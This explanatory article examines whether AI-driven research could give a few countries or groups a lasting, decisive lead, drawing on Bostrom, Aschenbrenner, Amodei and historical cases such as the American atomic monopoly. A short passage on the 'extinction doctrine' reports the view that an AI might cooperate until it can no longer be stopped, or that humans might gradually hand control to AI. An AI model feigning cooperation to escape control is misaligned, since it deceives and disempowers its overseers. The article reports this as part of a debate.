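# How AI-driven research could concentrate scientific and technological advantage in a few countries or small groups

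## The claim and the terms it uses

A number of AI developers, philosophers and security analysts argue that artificial intelligence could greatly widen the gaps between countries, and between companies, in how much new science and technology they produce, and perhaps make those gaps permanent. AI systems already do part of the work of research, from writing code to solving open mathematical problems. If research output comes to depend mainly on how many capable AI systems somebody can run, whoever has the best systems and the most computers could make discoveries faster than everybody else. Some of those discoveries would be better AI systems, which would widen the gap again. The leader could be a country, an alliance, a company, or a few people who control a company's or a government's AI systems. Critics dispute nearly every step of this argument, and the two sides often use the same words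 for different things.

### The technology

A modern AI model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets by training the program on huge amounts of data and practice tasks. Training takes computing power, or compute, which requires data centres with thousands of specialised chips each and the electricity to run them. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

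Running a finished model also takes compute, and the chips that trained it can be reused for this. Dario Amodei, head of the frontier AI company Anthropic, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the resources used to train one very powerful model could then run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The owner of a good enough model could therefore make as many copies of its best researcher as its chips can run, which a human research team cannot do.

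Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best people at that work, though some writers reserve the word for AI that outperforms all of humanity combined. An AI research network is a group of many AI agents (models that pursue a task over many steps, using software tools) that work together on research and are connected to data centres, databases and sometimes automated laboratories. One agent might search the literature while others write simulations or send instructions to a laboratory robot. Such a network could be very good at designing chips and poor at much else, so a lead in AI-driven research does not require AGI. However, most of the people who developed the idea that AI-driven research could concentrate advantage wrote about AGI or superintelligence, and their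 strongest claims are about those.

### Three claims in one

In its short form the claim is that whoever leads in AI will get so far ahead in science and technology that nobody else can catch up. That sentence contains three claims, and they need separate evidence:

1. A few actors lead in AI-driven research.
2. Their lead grows by itself, because they use it to get further ahead.
3. The lead becomes decisive, meaning large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else.

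A country can stay ahead for years without widening its lead. It may have more chips and better researchers and still remain a steady eighteen months ahead, because its rivals read its papers, hire its staff, buy its products or steal its designs. This spread of knowledge and technology is called diffusion. Commerce contributes to it, because a company that wants income from a model has to let other people use it. A country can have a first-mover advantage, the temporary lead that comes from doing something first, even if its technology spreads to rivals.

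A lead grows by itself only if its benefits feed back into it. The possible mechanism that writers on AI mention most is AI research done by AI, in which each generation of models helps to design and train the next, so the actor with the best models also improves them fastest. Amodei calls the result a "runaway advantage", but says only that the leader "may be able to" extend its lead. Money could have a similar effect. RAND, an American research organisation, introduced the term "decisive economic advantage" in 2026 for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

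A growing lead does not always give control over others. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter guide for an online reading group, pointed out that all the copies of an AI program combined might be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different people and organisations would own them. She added that new technologies usually end up this way. Several leaders can also hold one another back. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, conceded that the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few nations without any of them pulling far ahead of the others, but argued that AI could turn out differently.

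Being stronger than an opponent may not be enough to dominate it. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, observed that the United States was by every measure stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still did not get the governments it wanted there. He also distinguished the claim that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States can build it from where it stands today, soon enough to justify the investment. Advocates of an AI race tend to merge these claims, but someone can accept the first and still think the second is hopelessly unrealistic.

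The last claim can also come true without the middle one. In the discussion under Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined a sudden change in what counts as valuable. If AI research quickly grew from a small part of the world's business to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%, even if its lead was not self-reinforcing. Christiano thought this "not too likely", and less likely the more people see it coming.

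### Time lead and capability lead

An actor has a technological lead over another when it can do things the other cannot yet do, or can do the same things much better or more cheaply. The size of a lead can be stated as a time lead, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, or as a capability lead, which is how much more the leader can do than the follower at the same moment.

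Suppose that two countries run AI research networks and go down exactly the same path, with the follower one year behind. If research output doubles every year, the leader does twice as much research as the follower. Now let output double every three months. The follower is still one year behind, but a year now holds four doublings, and the leader does sixteen times as much. With a time lead of L and a doubling time of d, the ratio between the two is

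2^(L/d)

Nobody in this example has pulled away in time. The capability lead went from 2 to 16 because progress got faster for both countries. So when somebody writes that an AI lead will grow, it is worth asking which lead they mean. A time lead grows only if the leader moves along the path faster than the follower does. A capability lead can grow while the follower keeps perfect pace, and it can vanish just as easily: if the technology reaches a ceiling, the follower arrives at the same ceiling a year later and the ratio falls back to 1. (Sixteen times the research need not bring sixteen times the discoveries, either.)

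### How the idea developed

The oldest part of the argument is the feedback loop, which the British statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He also called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often leave out that condition, but *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* includes it.

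Good's passage is about machines and humanity, and its argument does not depend on who owns the first machine. National rivalry entered the discussion almost at once. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes a 1966 text by Cade, who argued that a superhuman thinking machine would take a major national effort to build and that a nation led by one "would quickly rise to a position of world domination". Cade concluded that some country was bound to try. He also warned that a government would spoil the machine's advice if it limited the machine's information, and would in effect hand the country over to the machine if it did not.

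Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied the vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technological and other superiority is large enough to allow complete world domination. It might use that advantage to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the global level. In Grace's summary of the chapter, the outcome depends on the gap between the first project and the next. Bostrom noted that leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. Whether such a gap matters depends on the speed of the "takeoff", his word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. This is the same arithmetic as in the two-country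 example above, but with a shrinking doubling time. Leaks, imitation, and governments that regulate or seize the winner's gains would narrow the gap.

Bostrom also distinguished the group that builds a system from the group that controls it. Five people may control a project that thousands of engineers work on, so any forecast about "small groups" depends on which group the forecaster is counting.

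In a reply included in Grace's guide, Christiano argued that a small group with better technology will normally still do research more slowly than the rest of the world. He also expected it to sell or lease its technology in most cases, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everybody else. He called such a jump conceivable but unlikely, and said the burden of proof is on those who think AI is an unusual technology. A large country would need a much smaller jump than a small team, because it starts with a much bigger share of the world's research.

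The idea reached a wider public in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a book-length series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. Progress would be at least ten times faster, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years at the old pace. He estimates that the American-led coalition had a lead of about that size over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

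Aschenbrenner's best-known line makes a stronger claim, that given a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". A tenfold speed-up would not be enough to support this, since three months would then equal only two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. For three months to equal twenty years, progress would have to run eighty times faster than before. Aschenbrenner relies instead on a threshold. He suggests that a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, and that the first superhuman systems might be decisive on their own, for instance by hacking an opponent's forces. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow progress. He also wants a long lead for safety reasons, because a country two years ahead can stop for six months to make its systems safe and still be ahead,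 which a country with a two-month lead cannot do.

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, contains the phrase many people now use for the whole idea, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei repeated the full definition in January 2026. The "geniuses" are copies of one model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. They can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work on tasks for hours, days or weeks without supervision. They have no bodies, but they can operate laboratory equipment and robots. Each copy can work alone or share a project with others, as human colleagues would. Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million of them appearing around 2027 and taking ten cognitive steps for every one a person takes, though he allows that the response time of the physical world may limit them.

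Amodei names the groups he worries might control powerful AI. In order of severity, they are the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic states that host large data centres, and AI companies, his own industry. AI companies have the chips, models and expertise, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Amodei says he does not mean the essay as a whole to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

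By then the argument had reached governments. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Mateusz repeats a criticism by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who found no evidence in the report for its claims about China's intention to do the same. Amodei returned to the subject in a June 2026 policy essay, which presents AI as a strategic weapon in the hands of nation-states, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

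### Who expects what

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts public statements by AI researchers, executives and commentators into three doctrines: dominance, extinction and replacement.

People who hold the dominance doctrine accept all three parts of the claim. They expect superintelligence within years. They argue that once AI does most AI research, even a small lead will grow until nobody can close it, and the leader can use it to build weapons and defences that make opponents harmless. Aschenbrenner is the clearest example. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic made a similar prediction about companies, saying that those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Not everyone in this camp wants to attack or threaten rivals. Aschenbrenner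 would have the United States wait until its victory is clear, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and no interference in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of the technology. All of them assume that the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it.

Holders of the extinction doctrine reject that assumption. They largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but they expect humanity to lose control of it before any country can benefit from its lead. Some foresee a sudden break, in which an AI cooperates until it can no longer be stopped. Others foresee a slow handover, as governments and firms that fear falling behind delegate one decision after another to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to study the problem systematically, puts the chance of human extinction above 95%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel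 Prize for work on neural networks, has spoken of even odds. Mateusz makes the related point that a system might be able to wreck or take over a civilisation and still be useless for helping one side win.

The replacement doctrine covers a looser group of people, who expect AI to take over some or most of the tasks that people now do, faster and at lower cost, but expect states, markets and the balance of power to survive. The group includes the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who both said that AGI was years or decades off, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who compares AI with electricity and microchips. They can accept that a few firms will lead, and some fear extreme concentration of wealth, but they do not believe that one actor could prevail over all the others. Most of the statements on which this category is based date from 2025 or earlier, and those about slow progress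 have become outdated fastest.

The scheme obscures a second reason to doubt a decisive lead, besides slow progress. The opponents Kokotajlo paraphrases allow for continuous growth across many projects, but they expect trade and theft to spread the gains and coalitions to form against any front-runner. Someone can believe this and still expect AI to be extremely powerful. Christiano, for example, made the case for diffusion in 2014, and Amadori and colleagues list his estimate of the chance of extinction as 50%.

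Amodei fits under all three headings. He has written that democracies might turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable one. He has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, including one caused by deliberate misuse, at 10 to 25%. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world in which AI cures most diseases while nations and economies carry on. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge in this way.

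## How long national technological leads have lasted

History is the best evidence available on how long technological leads last, and both sides of the debate cite it. Those who think a lead can be decisive point to the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Sceptics point to Britain, which industrialised first but later fell behind the United States and Germany. For each case, it helps to know how large the lead was, how it ended and what the leader gained, because even an enormous lead can bring little benefit.

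### Industrial Britain

In 1750 the United Kingdom produced 1.9% of the world's manufactured goods, while China produced about a third and South Asia about a quarter. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, a table from a history textbook, puts the British share at 4.3% in 1800, 19.9% in 1860 and 22.9% in 1880. In 1880 Britain had roughly 2.5% of the world's people, so the average Briton manufactured about nine times as much as the average person worldwide. By 1900 the British share had fallen to 18.5%, and the American share had risen from 0.1% in 1750 to 23.6%.

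The economic historian Paul Bairoch also estimated manufacturing per head. In Bairoch's index, which Macmillan reprints, the British level of 1900 counts as 100. The last two columns below convert the index into time leads, by asking how many years earlier Britain had stood where the other country stood. (They assume steady growth between the dates Bairoch gives, so they are rough.)

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany | American lag | German lag |
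|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 64 | 21 | 15 | 43 years | 68 years |
| 1880 | 87 | 38 | 25 | 40 years | 50 years |
| 1900 | 100 | 69 | 52 | 36 years | 49 years |
| 1913 | 115 | 126 | 85 | none | 35 years |

Britain's capability lead over both rivals peaked around 1860, when it manufactured three times as much per head as the United States and about four times as much as Germany. Its time lead over the United States stayed large for much longer, and there was almost no sign that it would soon end. It shrank by only seven years between 1860 and 1900. At that rate it would have lasted another two centuries, but it was gone by 1913, because the United States had advanced as far in under thirteen years as Britain had in almost fifty.

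Britain's manufacturing lead over China and India kept growing, partly because manufacturing in both countries shrank. Britain manufactured 16 times as much per head as China in 1860 and 38 times as much in 1913. Its lead over some other countries closed in the same decades, so whether Britain kept its lead depends on which country it is compared with.

Parliament tried to keep British technology at home. A law of 1719 aimed to stop skilled artisans from taking their trades abroad, and acts from 1774 onward banned the export of textile machinery and later of models and plans. Customs officers could search luggage for drawings, but the most useful knowledge was in people's heads. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill that used Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, sailed for America in 1789 without declaring his trade. He had rebuilt machines running at Pawtucket,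 Rhode Island, by the end of 1790, about nineteen years after Arkwright began his first water-powered mill. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, did the same in what is now Belgium from 1799. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills between 1810 and 1812, memorised what he could of the power loom and had a version built in Massachusetts. Parliament dropped the restriction on artisans in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

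The leaks are unlikely to have ended Britain's lead, because its advantage per head over the United States was larger in 1860 than in 1800, even though Slater's mill had opened in 1790. One man could copy a machine in a year, but it took generations to build an economy full of such machines, with the mechanics, coal, railways and customers they needed.

Britain lost its industrial lead while its own output was still growing. According to tables published by Fordham University, British industrial output doubled between the decade around 1870 and the years 1905 to 1913, while German output quadrupled. Britain mined about fifteen times as much coal as Germany in the early 1820s, but only about one and a half times as much by 1900 to 1904. The United States had more land and raw materials than Britain and, by 1913, twice as many people. German universities trained chemists and engineers for the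 country's dye and electrical industries. In 1913 Germany made 17.7% of the world's industrial goods and Britain made 14.0%, though Germany still produced less per person.

Britain's industrial lead gave it large advantages outside Europe. Steam gunboats helped it defeat China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and British cotton cloth displaced Indian cloth in India. But the East India Company had conquered most of India by 1818, when Britain manufactured only about three or four times as much per head as India, so factories cannot explain most of that conquest. The lead also helped Britain fund a dominant navy, but Britain could not prevent Germany or the United States from building factories, and British investors helped to finance American railways.

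### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. This four-year lead is one of the clearest that any modern state has had in an important weapon. Bostrom thinks it possible that during those years, and for a while afterwards, the United States either had a decisive military advantage or could have gained one.

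For most of that time it had very few bombs. The table compares year-end totals from a US Department of Energy (DOE) fact sheet with the higher series in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, compiled for *Historical Statistics of the United States*.

| Year | DOE | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The two series differ by a factor of more than two in some years but follow a similar pattern. The United States had a few dozen weapons at most until the end of 1947, and it added more than half of its 1949 total that year, when its monopoly ended. The DOE's figures for total explosive power work out to an average of about 20 kilotons per bomb until 1947 and 25 in 1949. These bombs were about as powerful as the one that destroyed much of Nagasaki, and at most a thousandth as powerful as some later thermonuclear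 weapons.

Few people knew how many nuclear weapons the United States had, and most of the officials who had to decide how hard to press the Soviet Union were not among them. The Federation of American Scientists article *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that had put the weapons under civilian control. McMahon complained that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

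#### How the monopoly ended

Soviet spying is the best-known reason the American lead in nuclear weapons did not last longer. The historian Michael Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Soviet Union had several highly placed agents inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, while the United States had no agents in the Soviet Union. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Soviet physicists learned from these agents in 1943 that a new element, plutonium, could fuel a bomb. They also learned that the Americans and the British were working on reactors that ran on natural uranium. The Soviet team had wrongly believed such reactors impossible because it had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator (the material that slows the neutrons down). Once the physicists knew that such a reactor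 was possible, they almost immediately found the right arrangement themselves, a lattice of uranium lumps. The bomb they tested in 1949 was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

Public sources also helped the Soviet programme. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project, partly to mark out which facts remained secret. The first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission suppress the reaction, and the second edition left it out. According to Ord, Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem mattered. The most valuable fact was that a bomb could be built at all. The United States could not hide this after Hiroshima, and Stalin's government expanded its programme at once.

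The United States also tried to restrict access to uranium. According to Gordin, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known supply. This slowed the Soviet project considerably, but uranium turned out to be fairly common. Ord reports that stocks the Soviets captured in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year.

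Spying probably shortened the American nuclear monopoly by two or three years. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), cites estimates that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Even with stolen information, captured uranium and a dictator who could divert resources from the civilian economy, the Soviet Union needed four years from Hiroshima. Gordin counts three and a half years for the American project and observes that no country has built a bomb faster since. The stolen information spared the Soviet Union some wrong turns, but it still had to build a nuclear industry.

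American officials expected their atomic monopoly to last longer than it did. Over three months in 1945, Groves gave the War Department, the House and the Senate three different estimates, the longest of them 15 to 20 years. Scientists without access to all the secrets, such as Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, guessed about five years and came closer. In September 1948 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet test would probably come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. A country that overestimates its lead has little reason to hurry, which may partly explain why the United States built only eleven bombs in 1946 and 1947 combined.

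#### What the monopoly bought

A few people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. According to Bostrom, the philosopher Bertrand Russell seems for some years to have favoured threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear war unless it accepted the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, "why not bomb them today?", though Bostrom adds that he may have said it only to impress hawks.

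Officials who studied atomic attacks on the Soviet Union were less confident that they would succeed. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed the existing plan for atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. The committee expected the attacks to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. In April 1950 a policy review known as NSC-68 rejected a surprise attack for much the same reason, and added that many Americans would find one repugnant. President Harry Truman publicly ruled out preventive war that September. The Soviet Union had already tested its own bomb by then, and most of the public debate about striking first took place after the best opportunity had passed.

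Threats short of war also gained the United States little during its atomic monopoly. The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed the communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin four months later. Truman's government sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal kept the city supplied. Soviet leaders tried to seem unimpressed. Gordin quotes Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, who announced in November 1947 that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret", almost two years before the Soviet test. Holloway concludes that the monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about starting a war but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look frightened.

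A determined American government might still have been able to dominate the world. Bostrom's wording allows for this, since a country can be in a position to achieve an advantage without ever achieving it. American factories produced 123 bombs in 1949, and a government that had reached that rate in 1946 would have had hundreds before the first Soviet test. It would also have needed the bombers, an accurate estimate of how much time it had, and a willingness to kill millions of people in a country that had been its ally a year earlier. The monopoly is therefore better evidence of what a cautious democracy does with a four-year lead than of the most that anyone could do with one.

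### Six races between the superpowers

Bostrom estimated how many months the second superpower trailed the first in six of what he called strategically significant technology races. These were the atomic bomb, the fusion (hydrogen) bomb, the launch of a satellite, the launch of a person, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and the MIRV, a set of warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target. The last column compares his estimates with the dates of the tests, flights and deployments.

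| Technology | First | Second | Bostrom's gap | Comparison with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 months | Matches the test dates |
| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1955 | 36 months | 9 months if the Soviet test of August 1953 counts |
| Satellite | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 months | Matches |
| Person in space | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 month | 10 months if only orbital flights count |
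| ICBM | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 months | By first full-range flight the USSR led by 15 months |
| MIRV | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 months | Matches the years of deployment |

The average gap is 26 months and the median is 20. These figures fit Bostrom's summary that such leads typically last from a few months to a few years, but half of the gaps depend heavily on what counts as having the technology. His table dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, but he calculates the 36-month gap from the 1955 test. He explains in a note that the earlier device involved fusion, but the 1955 bomb was the first to draw most of its power from it. For the ICBM, the choice of milestone changes which country led. The Soviet R-7 flew its full range in August 1957 and the American Atlas in November 1958, but the United States put its missile into service first.

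That early Soviet flight brought prestige and alarmed Washington. But by the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union, partly because that alarm had led Congress to spend more. Bostrom argues more generally that a rival's success shows that an invention works, and that fear of falling behind drives the effort to catch up.

The same table shows much longer gaps between the superpowers and other countries. China launched its first astronaut in 2003, 42 years after the superpowers launched theirs. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, France after 15 years, China after 19 and Pakistan after 53. But late starters did not always progress slowly afterwards. China took three years to go from its first fission bomb to a fusion bomb, compared with seven for the United States, and tested its fusion bomb before France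 did.

Leads seem to have shortened over the centuries. Bostrom notes that China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years and that Europeans took about a thousand years to learn how to make porcelain. Secrecy can protect leads even in software and mathematics, which need no factories and so might be expected to spread fastest. Cryptographers at a British intelligence agency knew the main ideas behind public-key encryption from the early 1970s, and academic researchers rediscovered them in 1976 and 1978. That lead lasted a few years and gave the agency very little advantage, because the world came to use the academics' version.

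### How long a technology takes to reach everybody else

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long technologies take to reach ordinary countries, rather than just the leader's strongest rival. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) examined 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. It defined the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Records seldom show when a country first used a technology, so the economists inferred the date from the curve of its later usage, which bends differently in countries that started recently than in those that started long ago.

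The average lag in adopting a technology was 45 years. Newer technologies generally arrived sooner. The lag was more than a century for steamships and less than twenty years for personal computers and the internet. Comin and Hobijn calculated that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries. Their 45-year average is consistent with Bostrom's 20 months, because a country can be two years ahead of its closest rival and half a century ahead of most of the world.

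A country can acquire a technology long before it uses it as intensively as the leader does. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries have been getting new technologies sooner and sooner after rich ones, but that the gap between them in how intensively they use those technologies has widened. The early American cotton mills fit this pattern, since the United States had Arkwright's machines for more than a century before it passed Britain in manufacturing per head.

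### Why the inventor may not be the winner

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding built a theory of national power on the difference between having a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer, and using it widely. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) define these technologies by three properties: they keep improving for a long time, they have many uses across many industries, and they bring their full benefits only when other technologies change to fit them. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. In American manufacturing, electric motors went from under 5% of installed horsepower in 1899 to 55% in 1919, and the effect on productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first practical dynamos.

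Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that a general-purpose technology adds most to a country's output decades after its invention, as it spreads across the whole economy. In this account, a country gains its advantage by training more ordinary engineers and technicians to adapt the technology to thousands of uses. Brilliant inventors matter less because their inventions spread to other countries. The book disputes an older theory that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting the profits before others can enter.

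Ding applies the theory to three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain's strength was its large supply of mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery for any trade. Cotton, iron and steam together made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing even in the 1840s. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, which looked like the industry of the future, while the United States trained many mechanical engineers and spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across industries. By 1913 the United States was ahead of both Britain and Germany in Bairoch's index. In the third, Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It did not, and Ding attributes this to the United States having more people who could put computers to work in the rest of the economy.

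Three cases with known winners are weak evidence for the theory, and each winner had other advantages. The United States, for example, had abundant coal, iron and farmland. Still, unlike a count of inventions, the theory explains why the country that leads in a glamorous new industry has repeatedly failed to become the leading economy.

#### Electricity as a military technology

*Engines of Power* extends the argument to war. Most studies of military innovation deal with particular weapons, but Ding and Dafoe chose electricity because it changed nearly everything in an army or navy without being a weapon. It lit harbours against night attacks, fired naval guns simultaneously, carried orders and powered submarines under water. It also made mass production cheaper, so a country could build many more aircraft.

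Militaries adopted radio slowly. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried its first wireless telegraphs in 1900, but its worldwide radio network was still patchy in 1914. Germany did not give its air force a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw that orders from shore would weaken a captain's authority at sea. Contemporaries were also poor at guessing which uses would matter, and expected death rays and electric shocks on the battlefield. Bradley Fiske, an American officer who held well over a hundred patents and had pushed for electricity in the navy for twenty years, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

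The main comparison is between Britain and Russia. The Russian military worked hard at electrification. It trained scientists, bought more electrical equipment than any other buyer in the country, and built naval mines good enough that Japan sent officers to study them. In 1904 it became the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle. But Russia had no leading electrical companies. It imported high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and the supply stopped when the First World War began. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity output per person until 1930. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few hand-operated Morse machines. Its troops sent messages that the Germans could read, and Germany took about 100,000 prisoners. Britain, which could draw on a large civilian industry, read German ciphers throughout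 the war.

Russia was also poorer than Britain in general, so Ding and Dafoe used submarines as a control. Submarines appeared in the same period and were at least as disruptive, but they had few other uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any foreign design, and used them effectively in the Black Sea. If poverty or backward generals explained the Russian failure, Russia should have done just as badly with submarines.

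Submarines are a useful but imperfect control. Russia depended on Germany for their engines and ran short of them in the war, so this supposedly narrow technology suffered from the same industrial weakness. Ding and Dafoe warn against generalising from one case. A broad civilian base probably mattered for electricity, but the evidence does not show how much of the gap it explains.

They also use the case to forecast that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the machine learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects could take until around the 2050s. They acknowledge in a note that adoption may be speeding up, and Comin and Hobijn's finding on newer technologies supports this. Another reason to expect a shorter wait is that AI can do some of the work of adoption itself, for instance by writing the software that connects it to existing systems. Electricity's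 effects were slow to arrive because people had to redesign factories, invent complementary devices and train electricians.

#### Why some military innovations spread slowly

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explained differences in how quickly military innovations spread by how much money and organisational change they require. A state can adopt an innovation more cheaply when more of the equipment also has commercial uses. Organisational change means new training, careers and ideas about what the force is for. Innovations that require little of either spread quickly, while those that require a lot of both may stay with a few states for decades, even if everyone can see how they work.

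Horowitz's clearest example is the aircraft carrier. Britain pioneered carriers at the end of the First World War and did not hide them, but by the Second World War only Britain, the United States and Japan operated them on a large scale. A navy needed the ships, the aircraft, the pilots and years of practice at launching and landing planes at sea, and it had to give its battleships a smaller role. The Soviet Union could afford carriers for most of the Cold War but never built a force comparable to the American one. Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs very little. It spread fast among newer militant groups, but older groups with established methods often did not adopt it. Horowitz's theory implies that a rich, flexible first mover can keep a military lead long after its rivals learn about the technology, while a rigid one can lose its lead in something it invented.

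Horowitz came to a more cautious view of leads in AI. In a 2018 article quoted by Ding and Dafoe, he suggests that military AI could spread quickly if it stays close to commercial AI, which would make "first-mover advantages" hard to keep and could narrow the gap between the United States and China. The political scientist Daniel Drezner made a similar argument about general-purpose technologies. Private companies lead in them and the fixed costs are low, so laggards catch up sooner than they do in a space programme, for example. Ding and Dafoe reply that a state can acquire a general-purpose technology, such as the dynamo, without having spread its use through its army.

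Part of this disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Horowitz and Drezner are right if a rival needs only a few good applications, such as the jamming of Japanese radios, which Russia did before anyone else had tried it. If the rival needs hundreds of applications at once, Ding and Dafoe are right. One of Horowitz's conditions for a lasting lead is that compute costs too much for all but the richest countries. A technology with fixed costs that high no longer fits Drezner's description.

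### The leads that people remember

The cases so far are all famous, which makes them a biased sample. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that people remember the nuclear race because a country either has the bomb or doesn't, whereas nobody "won" electricity in that sense. The essay makes an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which a six-month lead might give the leader fusion power and starships overnight, though its author doubts that this can happen while compute is the limiting resource.

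Scholars are also drawn to binary technologies because their arrival can be dated. Ding and Dafoe mention a systematic review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, that does not include electricity. An estimate of the value of being first based on those 60 cases would cover technologies such as tanks, carriers and missiles, but would leave out the kind of technology people most often compare AI to.

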